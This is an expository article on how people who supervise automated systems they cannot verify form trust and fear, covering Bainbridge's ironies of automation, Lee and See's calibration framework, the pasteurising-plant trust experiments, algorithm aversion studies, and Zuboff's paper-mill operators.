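# Trust and Fear in People Who Oversee Machines They Cannot Check

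## Overseeing a machine one cannot check

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person monitors it and can take over. Chemical plants, power stations, airliners and ships have worked this way for decades, and hospitals, welfare offices and software companies now run some of their work this way too. The overseer is the person responsible for watching the machine and stepping in when it errs, whatever their job title. The overseer's say varies by system. Some machines propose an action and wait for approval, some act unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, and some act first and report afterwards.

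To step in at the right moment, an overseer needs a way to tell whether the machine is right. Verification means checking this against evidence that does not come from the machine, such as a separate instrument or a calculation redone by hand. Very often the overseer cannot do this but is still responsible for the outcome, so she has to act on how far she trusts the machine and on what she fears. Engineers and psychologists have studied people in this position for about half a century, first in control rooms and cockpits and more recently among people who work with artificial intelligence (AI).

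### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considers industrial plants where a computer runs the normal process and a human operator deals with whatever goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who think operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take control when it fails.

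Taking control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a computer make such changes may have become inexperienced again. When an operator has to step in, something has usually already gone wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than in normal running. She also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator whose computer has just failed has to take over without that preparation.

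According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task", even for an operator who pays attention. The company installed the computer because it takes more variables into account than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. At most she can judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for those decisions, it is unclear why her judgement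 should settle the matter.

The more rarely a machine fails, therefore, the less practice its overseer gets at handling failures, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also suspected that the plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The decline in a person's ability at a task that a machine now performs is called deskilling. Bainbridge argued for it from other people's studies rather than her own measurements, and direct evidence came later, some of it from medicine. Her argument is consistent with automation making a plant safer overall. If a machine fails a tenth as often as a human operator did, but each failure is twice as likely to cause an accident because the overseer is out of practice, the plant has a fifth as many accidents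 as before.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and an act, which makes their findings hard to compare. Lee and See (2004) proposed keeping these apart in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help to achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An overseer relies on a machine when she accepts its output or leaves it in control. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, self-confidence and the time available also affect whether she relies on the machine.

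Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it. An operator at a pressurised-water nuclear reactor may rely on a system without trusting it. Some faults there develop too fast for any human response, within seconds, so the plant must have automatic protection, and the operator relies on it even if she thinks it badly designed. An official also relies without trusting when she doubts a program's recommendation but signs it off because her manager expects her to. A log in which staff accepted 98% of a program's outputs therefore shows that they relied on the program, but not why. They may have trusted it, feared the manager or been too busy to look.

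Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how good the machine is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Because trust can err in either direction, neither more nor less of it is better in itself. They also describe resolution, which is how sharply a person's trust separates good machines from bad ones. Someone who trusts a program that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity, the other property they add, is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a strong crosswind.

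An overseer could base well-calibrated trust on a machine's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Lee and See draw this distinction, which goes back to Lee's earlier experiments with a simulated pasteurising plant. They report that trust based on several of these can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. If people who cannot check a machine also do not understand its process and have no independent record of its performance, they have only the designer's account of its purpose to rely on, so their trust may be volatile.

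Poor calibration leads to two opposite failures, usually called misuse and disuse after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for a day or more. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the event is rare. If a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm sounds wrongly in 1% of the other checks, the overseer hears about ten false alarms for every true one, and ignoring the alarm starts to look sensible. Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. Bainbridge's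 leftover jobs are a good example.

Misuse includes automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An overseer who seldom checks is not complacent if the machine seldom errs and its errors do little harm. A trusting temperament is a poor predictor of complacency. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but they treat this as a question for further study.

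Algorithm aversion, a form of disuse, means avoiding a program after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past applicants had done there. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster.

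*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two results may be compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people see a program's mistakes, and people who have not yet seen any can easily start out well disposed towards it. If so, an overseer who cannot check the program's work has a particular problem, because she sees only the errors obvious enough to notice without checking.

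### What overseers are afraid of

An overseer can fear at least four things, and these fears do not all lead her to act in the same way. Fear of the machine's errors is the most straightforward. It is a fear of what will happen in the world (the plant will overheat, the patient will get the wrong drug), and evidence about the error rate can in principle justify or remove it.

Fear of blame can lead an overseer to defer to a machine however little she trusts it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may avoid rejecting a system's output or taking control from it because they fear the consequences if the system proves to have been right. Deferring does not always protect an overseer from blame, though. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in the Straits Times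 (2026), recalls the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in a complex automated system who bears the moral and legal blame when it malfunctions. Where an organisation treats overseers this way, they have reason to fear both overriding the machine and deferring to it.

An overseer who fears being replaced fears for her livelihood and standing. This fear can make her hostile to a machine that works perfectly, since that machine is the most likely to replace her. She can also lose much of her standing while keeping her job. Bainbridge observed that skill is a large part of a worker's status, inside and outside the workplace, and that people whose work has shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status that the job no longer supports.

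Felt loss of control is the experience of being responsible for a process that one can no longer steer or understand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connected this with operators' need to know that they can take over if necessary. She also cited a preliminary study in which operators of highly controllable processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic equipment. The study was correlational, and healthy operators may simply rate their plants more favorably, but it suggests that people can feel in control without running the process manually. A small amount of influence may be enough. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use imperfect algorithms if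 they can modify the output even slightly. This result is useful for anyone who wants staff to adopt a good program, but it is also slightly worrying, because a sense of control that comes from small adjustments would make people as willing to use a bad one.

Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure fear of computers, but the right remedy for a high score depends on what the person fears. Better error statistics, for example, will not reassure someone who expects to lose her job.

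### Why checking fails

Sometimes the overseer sees only the machine's output, and perhaps a display that the same machine generates, so she has no independent data to check it against. Automatic control can also hide a fault. Bainbridge noted that when a controller keeps correcting for a developing failure, the readings stay steady and the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. Institutions can withhold data too. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

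In other cases the overseer has the data but not enough time to check it. The Straits Times column gives the example of military targeting, where software has cut the interval between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person who nominally makes the final decision in that interval can do little more than agree.

Lack of knowledge is a separate obstacle. Even with every input on the screen and plenty of time, an overseer may be unable to tell whether a diagnosis or a proof is correct. Overseers then tend to defer to the system's apparent expertise, as the European Data Protection Supervisor points out. Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. This sacrifices much of the machine's advantage when that advantage lies in methods nobody can follow.

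Finally there may be too many outputs. Each one would be easy to check, but nobody can check them all, so the overseer has to choose how much effort to spend. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice for a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. If the system succeeds with probability *p*ₐ, the worker with probability *p*_w, and the worker detects a share φ of the system's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate of delegated work is

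*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ × *p*_w.

In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegating without checking therefore yields 65%, and delegating while catching every error yields about 91%. The worker has to catch about 38% of the errors to match the 75% she manages alone. But checking takes effort, and she weighs that effort against her own gains and losses, which differ from her employer's. Huang and colleagues show that a very small difference in two workers' ability to detect errors may lead one to check and the other to stop checking entirely. Both are behaving rationally, and neither has automation bias. Telling such workers to be more vigilant would not address the cause, which is the effort that checking requires.

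### When an override helps

How much can an overseer add when the machine is better than she is? Suppose that a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. Its overseer, working alone, is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a question which the machine gets wrong is no harder for her than any other. Of 100 questions, on average:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
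|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 76 | 19 |
| **Machine wrong** | 4 | 1 |

The two disagree on 19 + 4 = 23 questions, and the machine is right on 19 of those, or about 83%. Both are wrong on one question. Because there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one, and nothing alerts anybody to the error.

If the overseer always overrides the machine when they disagree, the final answers are her own, and 80% are right. If she always defers, 95% are right. If she could pick the right answer in every disagreement, 99% would be right, which is the machine's 95% plus the 4% where she alone is right. That 4% is the most she can add, and to add all of it she must override the machine on those questions and defer to it on the 19% where only the machine is right.

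Let *r* be the share she overrides of the four disagreements in which she is right, and *w* the share she overrides of the 19 in which the machine is right. The percentage of right answers is then 95 + 4*r* − 19*w*. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 87.5%, well below the machine on its own. An overseer who corrects half of the four and wrongly overrules the machine on only a tenth of the 19 reaches 95.1%, a gain of only 0.1 percentage points after looking into 23 disagreements. She beats the machine only if more than half of her overrides are correct, but when she disagrees with it, she has only a 17% chance of being right. To do better, she needs a sign that appears at least five times as often when she is right as when the machine is.

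*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines in general terms when a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. It cites a theorem by other researchers that a rule for combining the two answers cannot in general achieve this if it uses only each party's overall accuracy. The overseer must know something about the case at hand. In an old example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula reliably predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg.

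The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and they often aren't. Suppose the question is whether to stop a process, and both answers are equally common and equally hard. An overseer who wants to stop when the machine does not has only a 17% chance of being right, but if failing to stop would do more than about five times as much harm as stopping needlessly, she should stop it anyway.

Independence is the more fragile assumption. A person and a machine will tend to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same sources or rely on the same misleading information. The overseer can then correct fewer of the machine's errors, and more of her disagreements with it are her own mistakes. In the extreme case, she is wrong on every question the machine gets wrong, so every override does harm and even perfect selection between their answers gives no more than the machine's 95%. Her agreement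 also becomes weaker evidence that the machine is right. With independent errors, the two agree on 77 questions and are right on 76 of them. With completely shared errors, they agree on 85 and are right on 80, about 94%, which is no better than the machine's answer alone, though she may well feel confirmed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent and so counts it twice. In that model, the overlap makes the machine's advice less informative, and the double counting adds a further loss.

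Real errors fall in between. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI system's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and an AI model on 65.3%. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so always selecting the right answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%. If the errors had been independent, this 12.7% share would have been about 22%. In practice, selection did not improve accuracy on average. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the best selection rule for each one averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

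People who saw the machine's suggestions made errors more like the machine's. On questions the model got wrong, committees that saw three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided committees. On questions the model got right, committees with suggestions did better than unaided ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions where confidence was low: AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Most overseers see the machine's answer before forming their own, which is the arrangement least likely to keep their errors independent of the machine's.

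## The pasteurising-plant experiments on trust

In the late 1980s and early 1990s the psychologists Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray measured how an operator's trust in a machine changes while she works with it. They put people in charge of a simulated milk-pasteurising plant in which the psychologists could make a machine fail at any time. Because the psychologists knew the size and timing of every fault, they could compare each one with the operator's ratings of her trust before and after it.

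### The simulated plant

Raw milk collects in a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant from the published descriptions. In that version, milk leaving the heater at 70 to 85 °C counts as output. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk flows back to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, so she has to coordinate the flow and the heating. She must also keep the vat from running dry, because an empty vat shuts down the plant.

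In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each operator completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that made the pump respond inaccurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped steeply after each fault. John Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), adds that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials, so trust depended on the pump's recent history as well as its present state.

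### The trust equation

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, give it as follows:

*T*ₜ = 0.570 *T*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062 *P*ₜ − (0.062 × 0.210) *P*ₜ₋₁ − 0.740 *F*ₜ + (0.740 × 0.400) *F*ₜ₋₁

*T* is trust, from 1 to 10. *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of the fault. It is 0 when the pump works properly, and Lee and Moray coded it as 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the pump was off by 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The subscript *t* marks the present trial and *t* − 1 the one before.

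The first term carries over 57% of the trust from the previous trial, so trust changes gradually. The second adds 0.062 points of trust for every percentage point of performance, so performing ten percentage points better adds about 0.6 points. The fourth subtracts 0.74 points for each step in fault size, or almost three points for the largest fault.

The two remaining terms correct for what the first carries over from the previous trial. Performance and faults in that trial have already affected the trust it carries over, so without a correction 57% of their effect would remain in the current trial. The corrections reduce this to 36% for performance (57 − 21) and 17% for a fault (57 − 40). The remaining effect then shrinks by 43% per trial. Lee and Moray also tried adding terms from two or more trials back, but according to Raeth and Reising these did not improve the fit.

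When a plant runs steadily at 80% of its best performance, the equation gives a trust of 9.1. The table shows how trust changes if the pump is then off by 35% for a single trial and works properly afterwards. In the first case, the operator compensates and performance stays at 80%. In the second, performance drops to 60% for that trial.

| | Before | Fault | 1 trial later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later |
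|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No loss of performance** | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| **Performance drops to 60%** | 9.1 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

Trust falls by three points even when the fault doesn't affect performance, and a loss of performance lowers it by only another 1.2 points. Most of the recovery comes on the next trial, but some distrust remains after the pump is working normally again.

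In the equation, if the fault continues and performance stays at 80%, trust keeps falling and levels off at about 5.0. According to Jieun Lee, the 1992 operators' trust was instead lowest when the fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. Only better performance can produce such a recovery in the equation, so the operators may have been learning to work around the faulty pump. Jieun Lee also notes that their trust did not return to its earlier level, whereas trust recovered fully in some later studies of automated driving.

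The equation describes one set of data and generalises poorly. At any steady performance above about 88%, it gives a trust above 10, the top of the scale. The operators were also inexperienced. Raeth and Reising wanted to predict the trust of fighter pilots, so they added a term for danger and a longer memory, and extended the fault scale to cover complete failure. They acknowledged that no experiment supported the new scale. Their simulated novice pilots lost more trust after a fault than their simulated veterans, but Raeth and Reising had built that difference into the model by giving novices a shorter memory.

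### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a pump may still leave it on automatic because she thinks she would do worse herself. In 1994 Lee and Moray compared operators' trust with their self-confidence, meaning confidence in their own ability to control the plant by hand. Operators generally chose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true.

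Suppose operators rate their trust in the pump's automatic control and their confidence in running it by hand from 1 to 10. An operator who rates the pump 8 and herself 5 has a difference of +3 and leaves the pump on automatic. Her colleague rates the pump 8 and himself 9, a difference of −1, and runs it by hand. If a fault then lowers each operator's trust by three points, her difference falls to 0 and she could choose either, while his falls to −4 and he is even less inclined to switch to automatic. A newcomer who rates the pump 4 and herself 1 also has a difference of +3, so she leaves it on automatic with half the trust the first operator had before the fault.

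People who oversee a machine whose work is beyond them are often in the newcomer's position. They can lose much of their trust in the machine and still rely on it, because they have even less confidence in the alternative.

In John Lee's dissertation, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit for human behaviour, though part of the fit is due to the biases, which corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result.

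Choosing by the difference is sensible if both ratings are accurate. But if a machine is right 90% of the time, and its overseer is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 95%, she will override the machine too often even if she knows its error rate exactly. She needs to see her own record, and showing her the machine's won't help because she already judges the machine accurately.

### Faults that did no harm

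Muir adapted her theory of trust in machines from research on close relationships between people, which distinguished three bases of trust. Predictability is the consistency of the machine's behaviour, dependability is how far one can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen. She expected an operator's trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, as the relationship matured.

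In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) varied how accurately the pasteurising plant's pump followed its setting and how accurately the display reported what the pump was doing. Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered trust, even when it didn't affect the whole system's performance.

An operator who cannot see inside a pump has to judge it by how it behaves, so it can be rational to lose trust quickly over a harmless fault and regain it slowly. Suppose that half of all pumps are sound and half are defective, and that a sound pump behaves oddly on one trial in 50 and a defective one on one trial in five. A single odd trial then raises the probability that the pump is defective from 50% to 91%, whether or not any milk is lost. A normal trial lowers it only from 50% to 45%.

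When the operators began to distrust one function of a pump, they also trusted its other functions less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't.

The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee found the same pattern in his experiments. If trust is well calibrated, this is an efficient way to use attention. But an operator who overtrusts a machine rarely looks at it, so she is unlikely to see the errors that would correct her trust.

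### The replication that did not fit

In Muir and Moray's experiments, faith was the best predictor of operators' trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, which was not the order Muir had predicted. Later researchers cited this finding widely, and it influenced several theories of how people come to trust machines.

In 2021, Jieun Lee and colleagues published a replication of *Trust in automation. Part II* whose data did not fit the original findings. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications lists the outcome as failed. Lee's 2020 thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan trained for at least eight sessions, then ran nine versions of the plant. The pump's response was accurate, always 10% too high, or randomly wrong, and the display varied in the same three ways. Three students let the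 vat run dry, so the analysis covers only the other nine.

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, from the first use of the automatic pump to the experimental session. Muir and Moray had also concluded that trust depends mainly on a machine's competence. In Jieun Lee's data, ratings of the pump's "responsibility", meaning how far it did the task it was designed for, predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions. In a further experiment with engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor at most stages.

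Questionnaires of this kind probably cannot establish which basis of trust comes first in either experiment, so it would be a mistake to conclude that trust begins with dependability. The students' ratings of competence and responsibility had a correlation of 0.79, which rose above 0.9 in some versions of the plant. When people give nearly the same answer to two questions, small chance differences determine which answer predicts their trust better, especially in a sample of nine. The ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped similarly, and Muir and Moray had acknowledged the problem in their own data.

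The replication only partly reproduced the effect of faults on trust. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that showed random errors, but inaccurate pump responses had no significant overall effect. Most of the students noticed that something was wrong but could not tell pump errors from display errors. Jieun Lee had to guess some of the original settings, and a higher flow through the plant might have made the faults easier to understand.

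The students also kept the pump on automatic for about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s. In interviews, however, students said they found manual control hard and expected the automatic pump to score better. This fits the idea that they were comparing their trust in the automatic pump with their confidence in their own manual control.

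### What still holds

The claim that trust falls after errors and recovers with good performance does not depend on the disputed questionnaire analysis. Yang and colleagues tested it on a different task with 75 people. Each participant looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two pictures had been among them. They first answered alone, then saw the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and then gave a final answer. After learning whether this answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by more than a correct one raised it.

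Some of the adjustments were less rational. After a wrong recommendation, participants lost more trust in the aid when their own final answer was also wrong than when it was right, although the aid's mistake was the same. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. Participants also gained more trust when the aid was right and they had at first been wrong, which Yang and colleagues also classify as a bias. This larger gain is easier to defend, because a correct answer to a question that participants found hard is better evidence that the aid will be useful to them.

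The link between trust and use has also held up, though its strength varies. Muir and Moray reported a high correlation, whereas in Jieun Lee's replication the correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) reports two other process-control experiments in which people also allocated tasks according to trust. The relationship still held, but was weaker, when they thought their partner was human.

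All these participants soon found out how well things had gone, because the plant displayed a score and Yang and colleagues told people after each answer whether it was right. The experiments therefore show more about how trust responds to evidence than about what happens to it without any.

### Abandoning a forecasting program

The comparison between trust and self-confidence helps to explain the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015. Their participants turned away from a model whose forecasts were more accurate than people's throughout. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and two other studies, and almost twice as much error in a task about airline passengers.

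Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but their own errors did little to reduce their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a program faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. In the terms of the pasteurising-plant experiments, trust fell, self-confidence barely changed, and people switched to manual control.

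In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers asked people to predict high-school students' scores on a standardised mathematics test and paid them a bonus for accuracy. They told participants that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. About three quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Being able to adjust the model also led people to forecast more accurately, because even an adjusted model did better than most people did alone.

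In a second study, the amount of control hardly mattered. About 70% of people chose the model when they could adjust it, whether by up to ten percentiles, five or only two, compared with just under half when they could not change it. An adjustment of two percentiles can do very little about an average error of 17.5. It seems people wanted some say in the result and were not trying to calculate how much they needed.

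*Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg and colleagues, had already found a tendency to favour algorithms, and later research has not shown that aversion is the general rule. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, by Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants in total. People preferred AI to a human, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they considered the AI more capable and saw no need for treatment tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred the human, by 0.50 standard deviations.

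These averages cover very different tasks, and the human alternative was often someone other than the participant. They still suggest that asking whether people trust algorithms in general is not very useful. A person may welcome a program that detects fraud but reject one that chooses her medical treatment, before she has seen either make a mistake.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle

The forecasters gave up on a good program because they had seen it fail. In a Volvo test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers instead supervised a car that drove itself very reliably but not perfectly, and had no trouble for about 30 minutes. Then a vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the test car's path. The automation did not avoid it, so the driver had to brake or steer.

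Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also explicitly told some drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Unlike many overseers, these drivers could see the problem for themselves. The obstacle was visible through the windscreen, without relying on the car's reports, and avoiding it required no special knowledge. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers who saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. Half an hour of faultless driving had given them good reason to trust the car in general, but very little information about how it would handle this situation.

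The test track may have contributed, since a driver who believes that experimenters would never let her come to harm has a reason to wait that she would not have on a public road. On the other hand, 30 minutes is a short time to build trust, and owners of such cars may drive for months without seeing a failure.

Warning people about a system's limitations has had mixed results. Jieun Lee cites two driving studies in which people who learned about the limitations beforehand trusted the system less at first. At Volvo, such instructions did not prevent the crashes. A driver can know that the car sometimes fails to stop, and report a suitably moderate level of trust, but still not recognise in the second or two available that it won't stop this time.

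## Paper-mill operators and fear of the computer

The drivers on Volvo's test track could see the obstacle, but operators in pulp and paper mills lost this kind of direct evidence when their companies computerised the process and moved them into control rooms. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described the change in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), based on a five-year study of eight organisations, according to Publishers Weekly's *In Age of Smart Mach*. Three of the sites were paper mills, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* notes, and the others included a bank, an insurance company and a telecommunications company.

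### From the mill floor to the control room

Before computers arrived, operators walked around the mill and smelled, heard and felt the process. One man in Zuboff's book could tell how moist a roll of pulp was by slapping it. People learn such skills by watching, imitating and doing, and few can explain them. Zuboff gives the older example of James J. Davis, later US Secretary of Labor, who learned to puddle iron as his father's helper in a Pennsylvania foundry and never studied the chemistry.

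In the new control room at a mill Zuboff called Piney Wood, operators sat at terminals and watched coloured numbers, letters and graphics. The work was cleaner and safer than before. But as the psychologist Donald Norman pointed out in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), drawing on Zuboff's account, operators behind glass in a soundproofed room do not get the same information from meters and displays as they got on the floor. He called this mental isolation. An operator who doubted a moisture reading could once have gone over and touched the pulp, but from the control room she could only compare it with other readings from the same system.

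This is a loss even if the meter is much more accurate than her hand. Suppose that the meter detects 90 of every 100 bad batches and that she would detect 70 by touch. If the batches that the meter misses are no harder for her than the rest, she catches seven of those ten, and only three bad batches get through instead of ten. (She will also stop some good batches, so the extra check has a cost.)

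Norman blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. He imagined two airline captains, one who hands the controls to an autopilot and one who hands them to the first officer. If the aircraft slowly goes out of balance, the autopilot corrects for it silently. The first officer would probably remark that she keeps having to correct more, so her captain still knows what is going on even though he has given up manual control too. By this argument, better displays could give mill operators back some of what they had lost while leaving them in the control room. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to design such feedback well. Alarms were a poor substitute, because each one went off at a single threshold and there were far too many.

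Some operators went out to the equipment anyway. They had to pass through two automatic doors to get from the Piney Wood control room to the bleach plant, and the outer door would not open until the inner one had sealed. The men pried the outer door open by hand so often that after three years it no longer closed properly. Zuboff opens her first chapter with this story and presents it as a conflict between the workers' bodies and the new technology, though some of the men may just have been in a hurry.

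### What the operators feared

Zuboff wrote that workers described feelings of lost control, vulnerability and frustration "countless times". Burton-Jones collected passages from her book in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, including several about workers who felt they could no longer see or touch their work. One operator had always judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire. Now that he had only numbers to go by, he was scared of the boiler and felt he should be closer to it. Another compared being away from the floor to turning his back in a dark alley, and worried about what would happen if he pushed the wrong button.

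The first man feared a dangerous piece of equipment that he could no longer observe, and the second also feared his own mistakes. Neither was mainly afraid of the computer. Both were still responsible for the process, so this is a clear case of people feeling that they had lost control.

Operators distrusted the computer's data as well. One said the computer made the job easier but also more complicated, because you had to know what a number meant before you could learn to trust the technology. Some rejected the automatic controllers altogether. Lee and See use these operators as an example of people who trust automation too little.

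That may be unfair to the operators, since we can't tell from interviews how often the controllers and sensors were wrong. An experienced operator who turns off a controller because its readings don't match what he sees on the floor may be right. But if he felt cut off from the process, he would distrust even a perfect controller. The Christian Science Monitor also describes some workers who depended on a machine they didn't trust, and others who learned to rely on it completely.

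Unlike the mill operators, office workers could sometimes repeat the machine's work by hand. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a data analyst at a large bank who kept parallel records and recalculated most of her figures, so that a report took almost twice as long as it should have. At a bank branch, staff went on filling in paper tickets after the computer had made them unnecessary. Their operations manager said they needed something they could put their hands on to be sure the system was correct. The analyst was checking the computer's output, but the branch staff were doing so only if somebody compared the tickets with the computer's records. Otherwise the tickets only reassured them or served as a backup, which was the first reason the staff gave.

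### Skill in the body and skill with symbols

Zuboff called the old kind of skill action-centered. An operator learns it through physical work and uses it in the presence of the thing he is working on. She called the new kind intellective skill. It combines abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. An operator with this skill can work out what is happening in the plant from symbols on a screen and decide what to do.

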